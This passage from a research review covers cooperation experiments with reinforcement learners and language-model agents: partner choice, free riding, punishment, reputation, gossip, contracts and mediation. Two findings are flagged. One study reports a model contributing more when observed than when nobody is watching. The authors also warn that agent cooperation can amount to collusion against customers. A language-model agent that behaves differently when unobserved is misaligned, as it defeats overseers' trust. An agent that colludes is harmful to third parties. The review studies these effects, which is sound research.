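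The agents learned Out-for-Tat before cooperation because the rule is useful to any selfish agent. A defector earns 4 more points a round with a cooperative partner than with a defecting one, and a cooperator earns 3 more. An agent loses nothing by leaving a defector as long as the next partner is no worse. But when most agents follow the rule, only cooperators keep their partners, and cooperating becomes worthwhile. Agents that were only looking for better partners thus created the assortment that cooperation depends on.

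Late in training, about 20 percent of agents changed partners in each round, and agents that always defected made most of the decisions to leave. When Leung and Turrini made every agent follow Out-for-Tat from the start, more than 80 percent again came to cooperate, but mutual defection declined sooner. Having to learn the rule seems mainly to have delayed cooperation.

Agents can also learn Out-for-Tat in much larger populations. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, simulated a network of 1,000 agents with about 30 neighbours each. The agents learned when to cut a link, but tended to copy cooperation or defection from neighbours who earned more. Out-for-Tat became dominant, and everyone could end up cooperating if links changed often enough relative to how often agents copied each other. When links changed less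 often, some agents kept every link regardless of what the neighbour did, which reduced cooperation.

### Meeting strangers without information

A new partner's last move is a small piece of reputation, which an agent could escape by changing its name. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) therefore hid that move. They kept the 20 agents, the 20 rounds and the payoffs, but an agent knew nothing about a new partner until they had played one round together. Either partner could leave after any round. If only one pair broke up, its two members were paired again as strangers.

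The agents kept separate Q-values for the first round with a partner and for later rounds, so they could treat strangers and established partners differently. They could distinguish only seven situations: one for playing with a stranger, two for playing with an established partner (depending on whether that partner had just cooperated or defected), and four for deciding whether to leave. They did not discount later rewards, and they had no information about which round of the episode they were in.

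Learning went through five phases:

| Episodes | First round with a partner | Later rounds with the same partner |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Agents learn to defect, and then to stay or to leave only partners who cooperated | No settled strategy, frequent changes of partner |
| 100 to 10,000 | Largely unchanged | More defection; agents learn Out-for-Tat or always leave |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Largely unchanged | Out-for-Tat becomes the most common rule for leaving, and cooperation starts to increase |
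| 100,000 to 1 million | Largely unchanged | Always cooperating and tit-for-tat replace constant defection |
| Over 1 million | Most agents defect and stay | Cooperation stabilises; most agents follow Out-for-Tat or always stay |

Serial defectors leave partners who have just cooperated. This stopped benefiting them once nearly all agents defected against strangers, because the next partner would almost certainly defect. Agents therefore had a reason to stay after a bad first round, and only in the longer partnerships that followed could they learn that cooperation was better for them.

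Mutual cooperation reached about 75 percent of games after five million episodes and stayed near that level. The agents had developed a one-round trust-building phase without being programmed to. When they were matched at random, they again learned to defect.

Cooperation did not rise further largely because about a quarter of the agents still changed partners in each round. If strangers defect on each other, that turnover keeps mutual cooperation from going much above 75 percent of games. It would have reached 95 percent if every pair had stayed together for the whole episode and defected only in its first round.

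Russell and colleagues also let agents use separate Q-values for the first, second and later rounds. Most agents then defected in the first two rounds and cooperated from the third, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60 percent after 10 million episodes. Russell and colleagues think the extra choices and frequent changes of partner made it harder for agents to recognise which strategies worked well in the long run. The second round of defection may explain much of the drop by itself. If a quarter of pairs break up after every round, 75 percent of games take place after a partnership's first round, but only 56 percent after its second.

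### Why one opening round was enough

These results are almost the opposite of what the theory of trust-building predicts. In theory, one opening round of defection is not enough to sustain cooperation with these payoffs, because a player that defects gains 2 points immediately and loses only the same 2 points later, when it starts again. Two rounds are enough if players are fairly patient, yet the learners cooperated less with two rounds than with one.

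The finite length of an episode does not explain the difference. An agent that defects in the first round and then cooperates for 19 rounds earns 58 points. An agent that defects in every round, and whose partner leaves after each exploitation, alternates between 1 and 5 points and earns 60. Constant defection earns slightly more because nobody can respond to it after the last round. The learners did not know which round was last, so they could not target it, but this only weakens the incentive to defect and gives them no reason to cooperate.

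Random exploration can explain the switching but not the cooperation. Suppose an agent loses only 2 points by starting again. Under the exploration rule, it would leave a cooperative partner by chance 12 percent of the time. Since either partner can leave, 22 percent of cooperative pairs would break up after each round, which is close to the observed rate of switching. But if an agent gained as much as it lost by defecting, the same rule would make it defect on a cooperative partner half the time, and mutual cooperation could not reach 75 percent.

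The mix of strategies is a better explanation. A cooperator that loses its partner has to go through another opening round, and the next partner may also keep defecting afterwards. If a share q of the available partners do so, and cooperators leave them after the second round, the expected cost of finding a new cooperative partner is

(2 + 3q)/(1 − q).

This is 2 points if q is zero, 3.25 if q is 20 percent and 5.3 if q is 40 percent. Persistent defectors also do worse, because they meet each other more often. With q at 20 percent, cooperating after the first round earns about 57 points in an episode, compared with 52 for defecting throughout. Cooperation earns more than defection once q is above about 6 percent.

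A few persistent defectors can easily make up that share of the available partners, because cooperators stop looking once they find each other. In one simulation by Russell and colleagues, all the cooperators were paired with each other after five million episodes, and the defectors could exploit only one another. A cooperator that left its partner would have met mostly defectors. Ghosh and Ray's model of patient and impatient players works in much the same way. Some partners also stayed and retaliated instead of leaving, which reduced the reward for defecting for any agent that did not leave quickly.

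A mathematical analysis gives this explanation some support. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study simpler learners, each of which cooperates with a certain probability regardless of what its partner does. Cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. If pairs stay together only after both have cooperated, and an episode lasts two rounds, learning increases cooperation when

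b × V > 2c,

where V is the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating. If all agents are equally likely to cooperate, V is zero, and a partner who has just cooperated is no better than a stranger. If half of them cooperate 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent, V is 0.16, and b must be more than 12.5 times c. V cannot exceed 0.25, so b must always be more than eight times c, although the paper itself mentions only a minimum of four. Longer episodes make the requirement less strict.

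Cooperation increases under the same condition if pairs stay together only after both have defected. Cooperators then keep getting new partners, while defectors remain with other defectors. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the population ends up defecting. None of these rules makes the population fully cooperative.

The analysis shows that differences between agents can make partner choice effective, but not that they caused the 75 percent, because its agents cannot retaliate and do not learn when to leave. A direct test would replace the persistent defectors in the simulations with cooperators and check whether the other agents started to defect. Varying the amount of exploration would also help.

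### Information and the right to refuse

Agents that choose partners from direct experience alone have cooperated much less than the learners that could leave. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues had 30 agents pick partners as in the study by Anastassacos and colleagues, but each agent remembered only what the others had last done to it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20 percent. It rose to just over 40 percent when agents also learned about partner choice from games in which another agent had picked them.

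Having one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember what both players had done was enough to solve the problem, with more than 90 percent of games ending in mutual cooperation. In a population of 50, the figure fell to about 85 percent, but adding a second observer raised it back above 90 percent.

Agents in *Defection at First Sight* reached 75 percent despite knowing nothing about strangers, probably in part because they could leave a defector. Agents in the other study had to play with anyone who picked them. The experiments with people also suggest that partner choice works better when cooperators can turn defectors away. But the two simulations also used different payoffs and exploration methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of refusal.

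More information about partners can help defectors. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), Son, Hailes and Musolesi had 32 learners choose partners whose past moves they could see. When the agents saw only one past move but could tell who their partner was, mutual cooperation fell below 30 percent, because defectors had learned to find the agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents saw the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50 percent, and knowing identities no longer had a significant effect. A permanent identity may therefore be risky for an agent that cooperates with everyone, unless others can also see how its partners have behaved.

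Dasgupta and Musolesi doubt that reputation and partner choice can sustain cooperation in large populations without punishment. The simulations only partly address this doubt. Leung and Turrini got nearly the same results with 40 and 60 agents as with 20, and the network simulation had 1,000 agents, but the agents in both studies knew something about how their current partners behaved. Russell and colleagues did not test larger populations of agents who start without any information.

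### Limits of the simulations

The central result took five million episodes of 20 rounds, or 100 million rounds for each agent. That is 50 times as many as Leung and Turrini's agents needed to reach nearly 80 percent cooperation when they could see a new partner's last move. The owner of a database agent could not let it defect on real partners for anything like that long. The owner could train it in a simulation instead, but the agent would learn to expect partners like those it trained with. If other owners had trained their agents to expect cooperation from the first round, an agent that opened with defection might lose every partner it met.

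The agents also had only seven situations to learn about, so each came up repeatedly, whereas a working agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. When the third stage added four more situations, cooperation fell by about 15 percentage points. An agent that can generalise across situations might learn much faster, but it could also discover ways of cheating that these agents could not represent.

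Every agent in the central study saw its partner's last move without error. If cooperation sometimes looked like defection, two cooperators who strictly followed Out-for-Tat would soon separate, and each would then face another opening round of defection with a new partner. The learners could not learn to wait for several bad results before leaving, because their Q-values track only the partner's last move.

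The results may also depend on the learning method. Leung and Turrini warn that cooperation may be less stable if agents explore at a fixed rate, since Boltzmann exploration lets an agent keep a clearly better partner most of the time. All the agents in each simulation used the same method and settings. Agents from competing companies would differ, and a faster learner might exploit the others before they adjusted.

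Finally, all these games had two players, so an agent always knew who had defected. They don't show whether agents could learn when to leave a larger group, such as the four companies with their shared database.

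## Language-model agents in contribution games: free riding and the mechanisms compared

A language-model agent is a large language model that reads a description of the situation and chooses an action. Reinforcement learners need millions of rounds to learn how to treat a partner, but a language-model agent can follow a coherent strategy from the first round. That strategy depends on its training and instructions. The amount these agents contribute without partner choice is the baseline for judging what partner choice adds.

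### A choice between two groups

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents, all running the same model, played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members.

In one of the groups, members could then use a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The description of the rules suggests that only this group received the second allowance, but the reported earnings make sense only if every group did. With that allowance, each agent earns 52 tokens if all contribute everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

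Agents saw what everyone in both groups had done, but identifiers changed every round, so no agent could follow or avoid a particular partner. Moving to a smaller group did not make contributing profitable, although it can in the optional public goods game. With a multiplier of 1.6, a contributed token returns 0.23 to its contributor in a group of seven and 0.80 in a group of two, both less than the token contributed.

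Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Free riders | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
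| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

In the 2006 human experiment on which this one was modelled, contributions averaged 18.3 tokens, and about 93 percent of participants ended in the group with sanctions. Most of the non-reasoning models followed the same pattern. The agents running o1-mini mostly went to the other group, where nobody could punish them, and their contributions fell to zero. One agent's stated reason was that, without sanctions, contributing nothing was the best way to maximise its own gain.

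Exit thus helped free riders at least as much as contributors. People who free ride have also tended to choose groups without punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that contributions correlated strongly with membership of the group with sanctions, but the choice of group does not fully explain how much agents contributed. Agents running o3-mini at medium effort never left the group with sanctions, yet contributed only about half of their tokens. GPT-4o-mini agents were outside that group 41 percent of the time and never free rode.

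The experiment provides little evidence about sorting, because all seven agents ran the same model and any agent could enter either group. Two of the reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, also played only one game each.

All the models spent more on rewards than on punishment, whereas people had spent more on punishment. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total. GPT-4o's agents hardly punished and earned the most, although three other models contributed more. The agents running o3-mini at high effort would have earned 47.5 tokens a round from their contributions alone, but they earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

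### Reasoning, instructions and habit

More recent models free ride even without extended reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time, though only about 20 percent of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

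The instructions may matter as much as the training. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied the instructions directly. Six copies of a model started with 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. The target was 120 units, or 20 per player. If the pool fell short, there was a chance, which the researchers varied, that all players would lose whatever they had kept.

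At a risk of zero, contributing costs the player and benefits nobody. Four of the five models nevertheless contributed, most of them close to an equal share. Their contributions fell, in most cases sharply, when the prompt stated that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered:

| Average contribution at zero risk (out of 40) | Neutral wording, no goal | Own payoff stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|
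| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A model's contributions without a stated goal are therefore a poor guide to what it will do for an owner who wants it to serve only the owner's interests. At a risk of 10 percent, a player who contributes nothing can expect to keep 36 units even if the group fails, compared with 20 for one who contributes an equal share and sees the group succeed. Yet even with a selfish goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20. Huynh and colleagues point out that strong risk aversion could produce this pattern. They tested only one phrasing of the goal, with ten games per condition.

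### Punishment that does not raise contributions

AI agents' self-interest was one reason to doubt that punishment would work as well among them as it did among students. Teo (2026) reports another in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. He simulated Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's four-player game, with its original punishment rules, using Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

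| | Final round without punishment (out of 20) | Final round with punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' stayed level or rose. Punishment therefore had less of a decline to prevent among the models, which explains part of the contrast. But it also didn't bring any of the models close to the 15.2 tokens that people reached.

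In three of the models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Revenge does not seem to explain this, since receiving punishment in one round hardly affected how much these agents punished in the next. Teo concludes that they targeted high contributors from the first round, before anyone had a reason for revenge. This is true of the 1.5- and 14-billion models, but the 7-billion model mostly punished low contributors in the first round. The largest model punished low contributors throughout, but its contributions still did not rise. Punishment works only if the punished agent contributes more afterwards, and these models seem to have adjusted little from one round to the next.

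The study is a working draft about one family of small, older models. Its software counted unreadable punishment decisions as decisions not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than the data show. The study is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a rule can fail among agents even in the same game where it worked for people.

### Visible contributions

Being watched may be enough to change an agent's behaviour. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), groups of ten agents played ten rounds. Each agent contributed a share of its current wealth, and the experimenters tripled the pool and divided it equally. In half of the sessions, agents saw what each of the others had contributed, and in the rest they saw only the average. They could not punish, exclude or leave anyone.

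When contributions were hidden, the share that agents contributed began at about 55 percent and fell by 3.1 percentage points a round. Making contributions visible offset this decline almost exactly. Replacing one agent in ten with a program that always contributed everything had a similar effect. These estimates seem to apply to DeepSeek-V3, which Hu and colleagues used as the baseline for comparing models. GPT-4.1's contributions fell faster, while those of Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently rose slightly even when hidden.

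The game is a weaker test of free riding than the standard one because wealth carries over between rounds. If the other nine agents always contribute half their wealth, an agent that contributes one more token gets back 0.3 tokens immediately. The others are then richer and contribute more, so the agent gets back another 0.41 tokens in the next round and 0.75 in the one after. The total of 1.46 is more than the token it contributed, so a selfish agent that plans ahead gains by contributing until shortly before the end.

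After the tenth round, each agent played once more, with nine strangers and no history. GPT-4.1 then contributed very little, unless its earlier rounds had included both visible contributions and two programs that always contributed. In that setting, it had also contributed more than it expected the others to. Hu and colleagues call this a chameleon effect and attribute it to training that rewards models for winning approval, but the experiment did not test that explanation. An owner who chooses partners by their public record may find that they behave differently when nobody is watching.

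### Larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write their strategies in advance, which reduced the computation needed to study large groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini were each instructed to be either selfish or collectively minded. They described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program. The programs played 20 rounds and received only the number of players who had contributed in earlier rounds, not their identities.

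The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of others, and were more likely to copy those who earned more. In the public goods game with groups of four, users ended up with 65 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, and 40 percent of them had collectively minded agents. With groups of 64, the figures were 4 percent and 11 percent.

The return on contributing also fell as the group grew, because the multiplier stayed at 2. A contributed token returned 0.50 to its contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the contributor's net loss per token almost doubled. Part of the decline may come from this larger loss and would disappear if the multiplier grew with the group.

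Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some consist, by chance, entirely of collectively minded agents. If 40 percent of agents are collectively minded, about one in 39 groups of four will contain only such agents, but practically no group of 64 will. Retaliation is probably also weaker in large groups, because one free rider noticeably lowers the number of contributors among four players but barely changes it among 64.

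Population size can affect which models spread, even when group size stays the same. In the simulations of Huynh and colleagues, groups always had six members. When the whole population was a single group, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than the rest of its group and so earned more. At a risk of 90 percent, groups then reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, imitation instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed an equal share. An agent that harms its own group gains less from doing so when it also competes with agents in other groups.

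### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in every possible combination. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named the higher price then pays the other $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

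With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, the mechanisms work as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners at random after every round and see their recent actions. In a second version, they also see how those partners' earlier partners had behaved, and so on.
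- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator act for them, knowing in advance what it will do. It could, for example, cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player then earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the partner defects, both choices earn 1.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector must pay a cooperating partner 2 points, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then better whatever the partner does.

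The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and then they all voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common.

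| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After successful models have multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms if repeated interactions are likely enough to continue. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory does not predict which mechanism will work best. The ranking is also uncertain, because the error ranges of adjacently ranked mechanisms overlap.

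Contracts and mediation depend on outside support that repetition does not need. A contract works much like a fine, except that the payment goes to the injured player instead of being lost. Somebody must still observe what each player did and collect the payment. The four companies with a shared database would therefore still have the original problem of finding out which agents checked their entries. A mediator that ran all four agents would avoid this problem, since it would only need to know which companies had handed over control. But the companies would have to trust it with their computing time.

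Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues attribute this to the model sometimes being too generous.

### Why reputation did poorly

Tewolde and colleagues offer several tentative explanations for the low scores under reputation. Free riding may seem safer when partners keep changing, and a few defectors can make interactions worse for everyone they meet. The models may also have had trouble with long histories, since shorter ones led to more cooperation. That could explain why adding the records of earlier partners did not help, even though in theory those records show whether a partner defected to exploit someone or to retaliate.

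In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except the two versions of Gemini free rode or undercut their partners in 50 to 100 percent of cases. Later, they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected. Surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Agents therefore gained nothing from a good record and had no reason to build one.

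The rules probably made matters worse, because an agent that meets a known defector must either cooperate and be exploited or defect and damage its own record. Reinforcement learners that played tit-for-tat had the same problem when other agents chose partners based on each candidate's last move. An agent that could refuse the defector would avoid both outcomes. The main text of *CoopEval* describes no variant in which agents can leave, refuse or choose a partner, although one of its authors, Conitzer, had analysed leaving in earlier work with Berker. The low scores are therefore evidence against records that agents can use only to decide how to treat an assigned partner. Such records did not help people either in the experiment by Corten and colleagues. Later studies have let language-model agents gossip and change their network partners.

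### When successful models multiply

Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection brought the population close to full cooperation, and the large differences between these three mechanisms disappeared. Those differences had come partly from weaker models that used the mechanisms badly. These models earned less, so they became rare. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.243 under mediation because it sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

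Repetition is the most interesting of the three because it needs neither a mediator nor enforceable contracts, but the games had only two or three players. The programs in the study by Willis and colleagues also met repeatedly, for 20 rounds, yet in groups of 64 the same kind of selection led to almost no cooperation. Repetition's success in small groups may therefore not carry over to large ones.

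The simulation also chose only among six existing models and never introduced a new strategy. In Graser and colleagues' simulations, where new strategies kept appearing by chance, cooperation repeatedly collapsed. A score of 1.000 means that the cooperative models did better than the other models in the test, but they might not withstand an agent designed to exploit them.

There was no corresponding result for reputation. Partners changed in every round, so the researchers could not calculate what each model would earn against a given mixture of the others.

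### Cooperation at the expense of others

A high score in these games benefits the players but not necessarily anyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents that disregard the interests of others can amount to collusion and reduce overall welfare, and they recommend using their results with caution. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents that both name $5 count as full cooperators. If they were competing sellers, their customers would pay $5 instead of the $2 that undercutting leads to.

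The same mechanisms can support either useful cooperation or collusion. A contract that makes a company pay for skipping its share of the database work has the same form as one that makes a seller pay for lowering its price. Partner choice carries the same risk, since agents that can drop free riders can also drop partners that refuse to collude.

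## Language-model agents that can choose or refuse partners

Only a few studies have let language-model agents change partners in a game where cooperation requires a sacrifice, and none of those below compares the same agents with and without that option. They give some evidence of how agents use an option to drop or refuse a partner, but only weak evidence that the option makes them cooperate.

### Eight agents on a changing network

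In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2025), Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues placed eight agents on a network for 16 rounds. Each agent started with $1.00. In each round, it either paid $0.05 per neighbour to give each of them $0.10, or paid nothing. A program then picked one of its neighbours or non-neighbours at random, and the agent decided whether to cut the link to that neighbour or add a link to that non-neighbour. The agents did not know how long the game would last.

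The researchers presented the study at a workshop in October 2025. They used four small, freely available models, most of them already old by then. One model ran all eight agents in some groups, while in mixed groups each model ran two. The ranges in the table cover three kinds of starting network.

| Model | Cooperation in mixed groups | Cooperation in groups of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 94–100% | 100% |
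| Llama 3 | 87–97% | 86–100% |
| Gemma 3 | 44–81% | 19–76% |
| Phi-3 | 28–37% | 32–43% |

When all agents in a group ran the same model, networks of Mistral or Llama 3 agents tended to gain links, while those of less cooperative models such as Gemma 3 lost them. This would be expected if agents keep links to cooperators and drop links to defectors. But agents could change their links in every condition, so the study cannot show that this freedom raised cooperation. Mistral agents might have cooperated just as much on a fixed network.

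Agents in the mixed groups showed little sign of shutting out defectors. As in the experiment by Rand and colleagues, a cooperator gains from a link only if the neighbour cooperates more than half the time. On the densest starting network, Phi-3 agents cooperated only 28 percent of the time. Yet from the third round on, agents there had an average of 6.5 neighbours out of a possible seven, so on average 26 of the 28 possible links existed. The two Phi-3 agents must therefore have kept at least 11 of their 13 possible links on average.

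Fardnia and colleagues also report that cooperation was highest on networks that began with purely random links, and they attribute this to the random structure. The number of links may explain it just as well. In the mixed groups, agents started with an average of 2.5 neighbours on the random network and 6.25 on the densest one, so cooperating cost about $0.13 a round on the random network and $0.31 on the densest. An agent that got nothing back could afford to cooperate for eight rounds on the random network and three on the densest.

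### Leaving a match early

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six agents running the same model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another. Either player could end a match after any round and move on to its next opponent. Each agent had too few rounds to play every match to full length, so staying with a defector used up rounds it could have spent with a better partner.

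With two of the three models tested, agents cooperated most when they met both teammates and rivals and had to seek a high score for both themselves and their team. But agents could leave in every condition here too, so the result concerns competition between teams rather than the option to leave. The tournament also fixed the list of opponents, and an agent that left a bad partner could not spend more time with a good one it had already met.

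### Reputations and links

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet, in which agents judge each other and choose their links accordingly. After each meeting, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words, gives it a score from −1 to 1 and decides whether to meet that partner again. It also describes its own reputation, and may gossip about the partner to a third agent. The listener rates the gossip's credibility and can then drop its own link to that partner.

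Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini played three games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that inconvenienced them but helped the whole community. In the third, an investor handed money to a partner who had promised to share the proceeds. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

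| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Two other models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose from 10 to 95 percent with Qwen3 Plus and from 25 to 95 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Half of the agents had instructions that described them as altruistic, and the other half as self-interested people who often put their own gain first, even at others' expense. The altruists alone cannot account for the 93 percent cooperation rate, because if all agents count equally, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86 percent of the time. Without RepuNet, even the altruists cooperated at most 18 percent of the time.

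It is less clear whether partner choice mattered. Agents without RepuNet could also form links, and the study did not test agents that had reputations but could not choose whom to meet. After every meeting, the system also made agents write about how others saw them, which may have encouraged cooperation by itself.

In the energy programme, something other than partner choice seems to have raised participation. Agents chose whom to talk to, but everyone benefited from the energy saved, so a free rider that lost all its links lost only conversations. Participation was still 66 percentage points higher with RepuNet. The four companies with a shared database are in much the same position. But an agent that cared only about its payoff would have no reason to mind a bad reputation that didn't lower that payoff.

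### Refusing to help

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave every agent a selfish goal and had them play the donation game, in which a donor decides whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Agents switch between the two roles from round to round and never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor. After each round, the recipient posts a public message about what the donor did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors can read these messages and refuse to help an agent that has refused others.

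Suppose all donors help anyone with a clean record and nobody else, and all messages are true. A donor who helps pays c now and receives b in the next round, and the same exchange repeats every two rounds. If it refuses a deserving recipient, it saves c but nobody ever helps it again. With a discount factor γ, helping is worthwhile if γb ≥ c, or

γ ≥ c/b.

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, γ needs to be only 0.2. When players can leave their partners and know nothing about strangers, they need to be more patient and to begin each partnership with a period of defection. Here the record makes both unnecessary, provided that agents cannot return under a new name. If agents know the number of rounds, cooperation unravels from the last round backward. Even in a game without a fixed end, universal refusal remains an equilibrium.

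The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. In the version without a fixed end, agents helped in the following share of cases:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
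| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The last three figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points over five runs. The games were also short. The reported scores imply that each agent decided only four times whether to help, so the experiment does not show that cooperation would last.

When the game had a known end, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when there was gossip, while some of the others kept helping although it was not in their interest. Cooperation also rose with the discount factor, especially among the reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives but not inherently less cooperative. This qualifies the finding of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose reasoning models free rode in a game where agents could not track one another's individual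 records.

Donors in this game could refuse to help a recipient but could not look for a better one, so they had no choice of partner. Unlike punishment, refusing saves the donor money, so a selfish agent is willing to do it.

Records worked much better here than in the games of Tewolde and colleagues, where reputation scored well below repetition. This may be partly because a message can explain why a donor refused, while the agents in those games had to interpret a bare list of moves. Of the justifications they gave under reputation, 58 percent expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed what the digits meant. Even with that agreement, several models did worse than they had with messages.

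The study also addresses two objections to earlier work. Zhu and colleagues point out that Ren and colleagues included altruistic agents, and that Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave donors central access to others' records in a game with a known end. According to Horibe and Toyokawa's *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model*, earlier results with the donation game showed that cooperation evolved with Claude but not with Gemini or GPT-4o. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, lists their later paper with Itao, *Emergence of reputation-based cooperation in LLM agents* (2026), among studies in which language models form reputations and reward those who have helped others.

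### False reports
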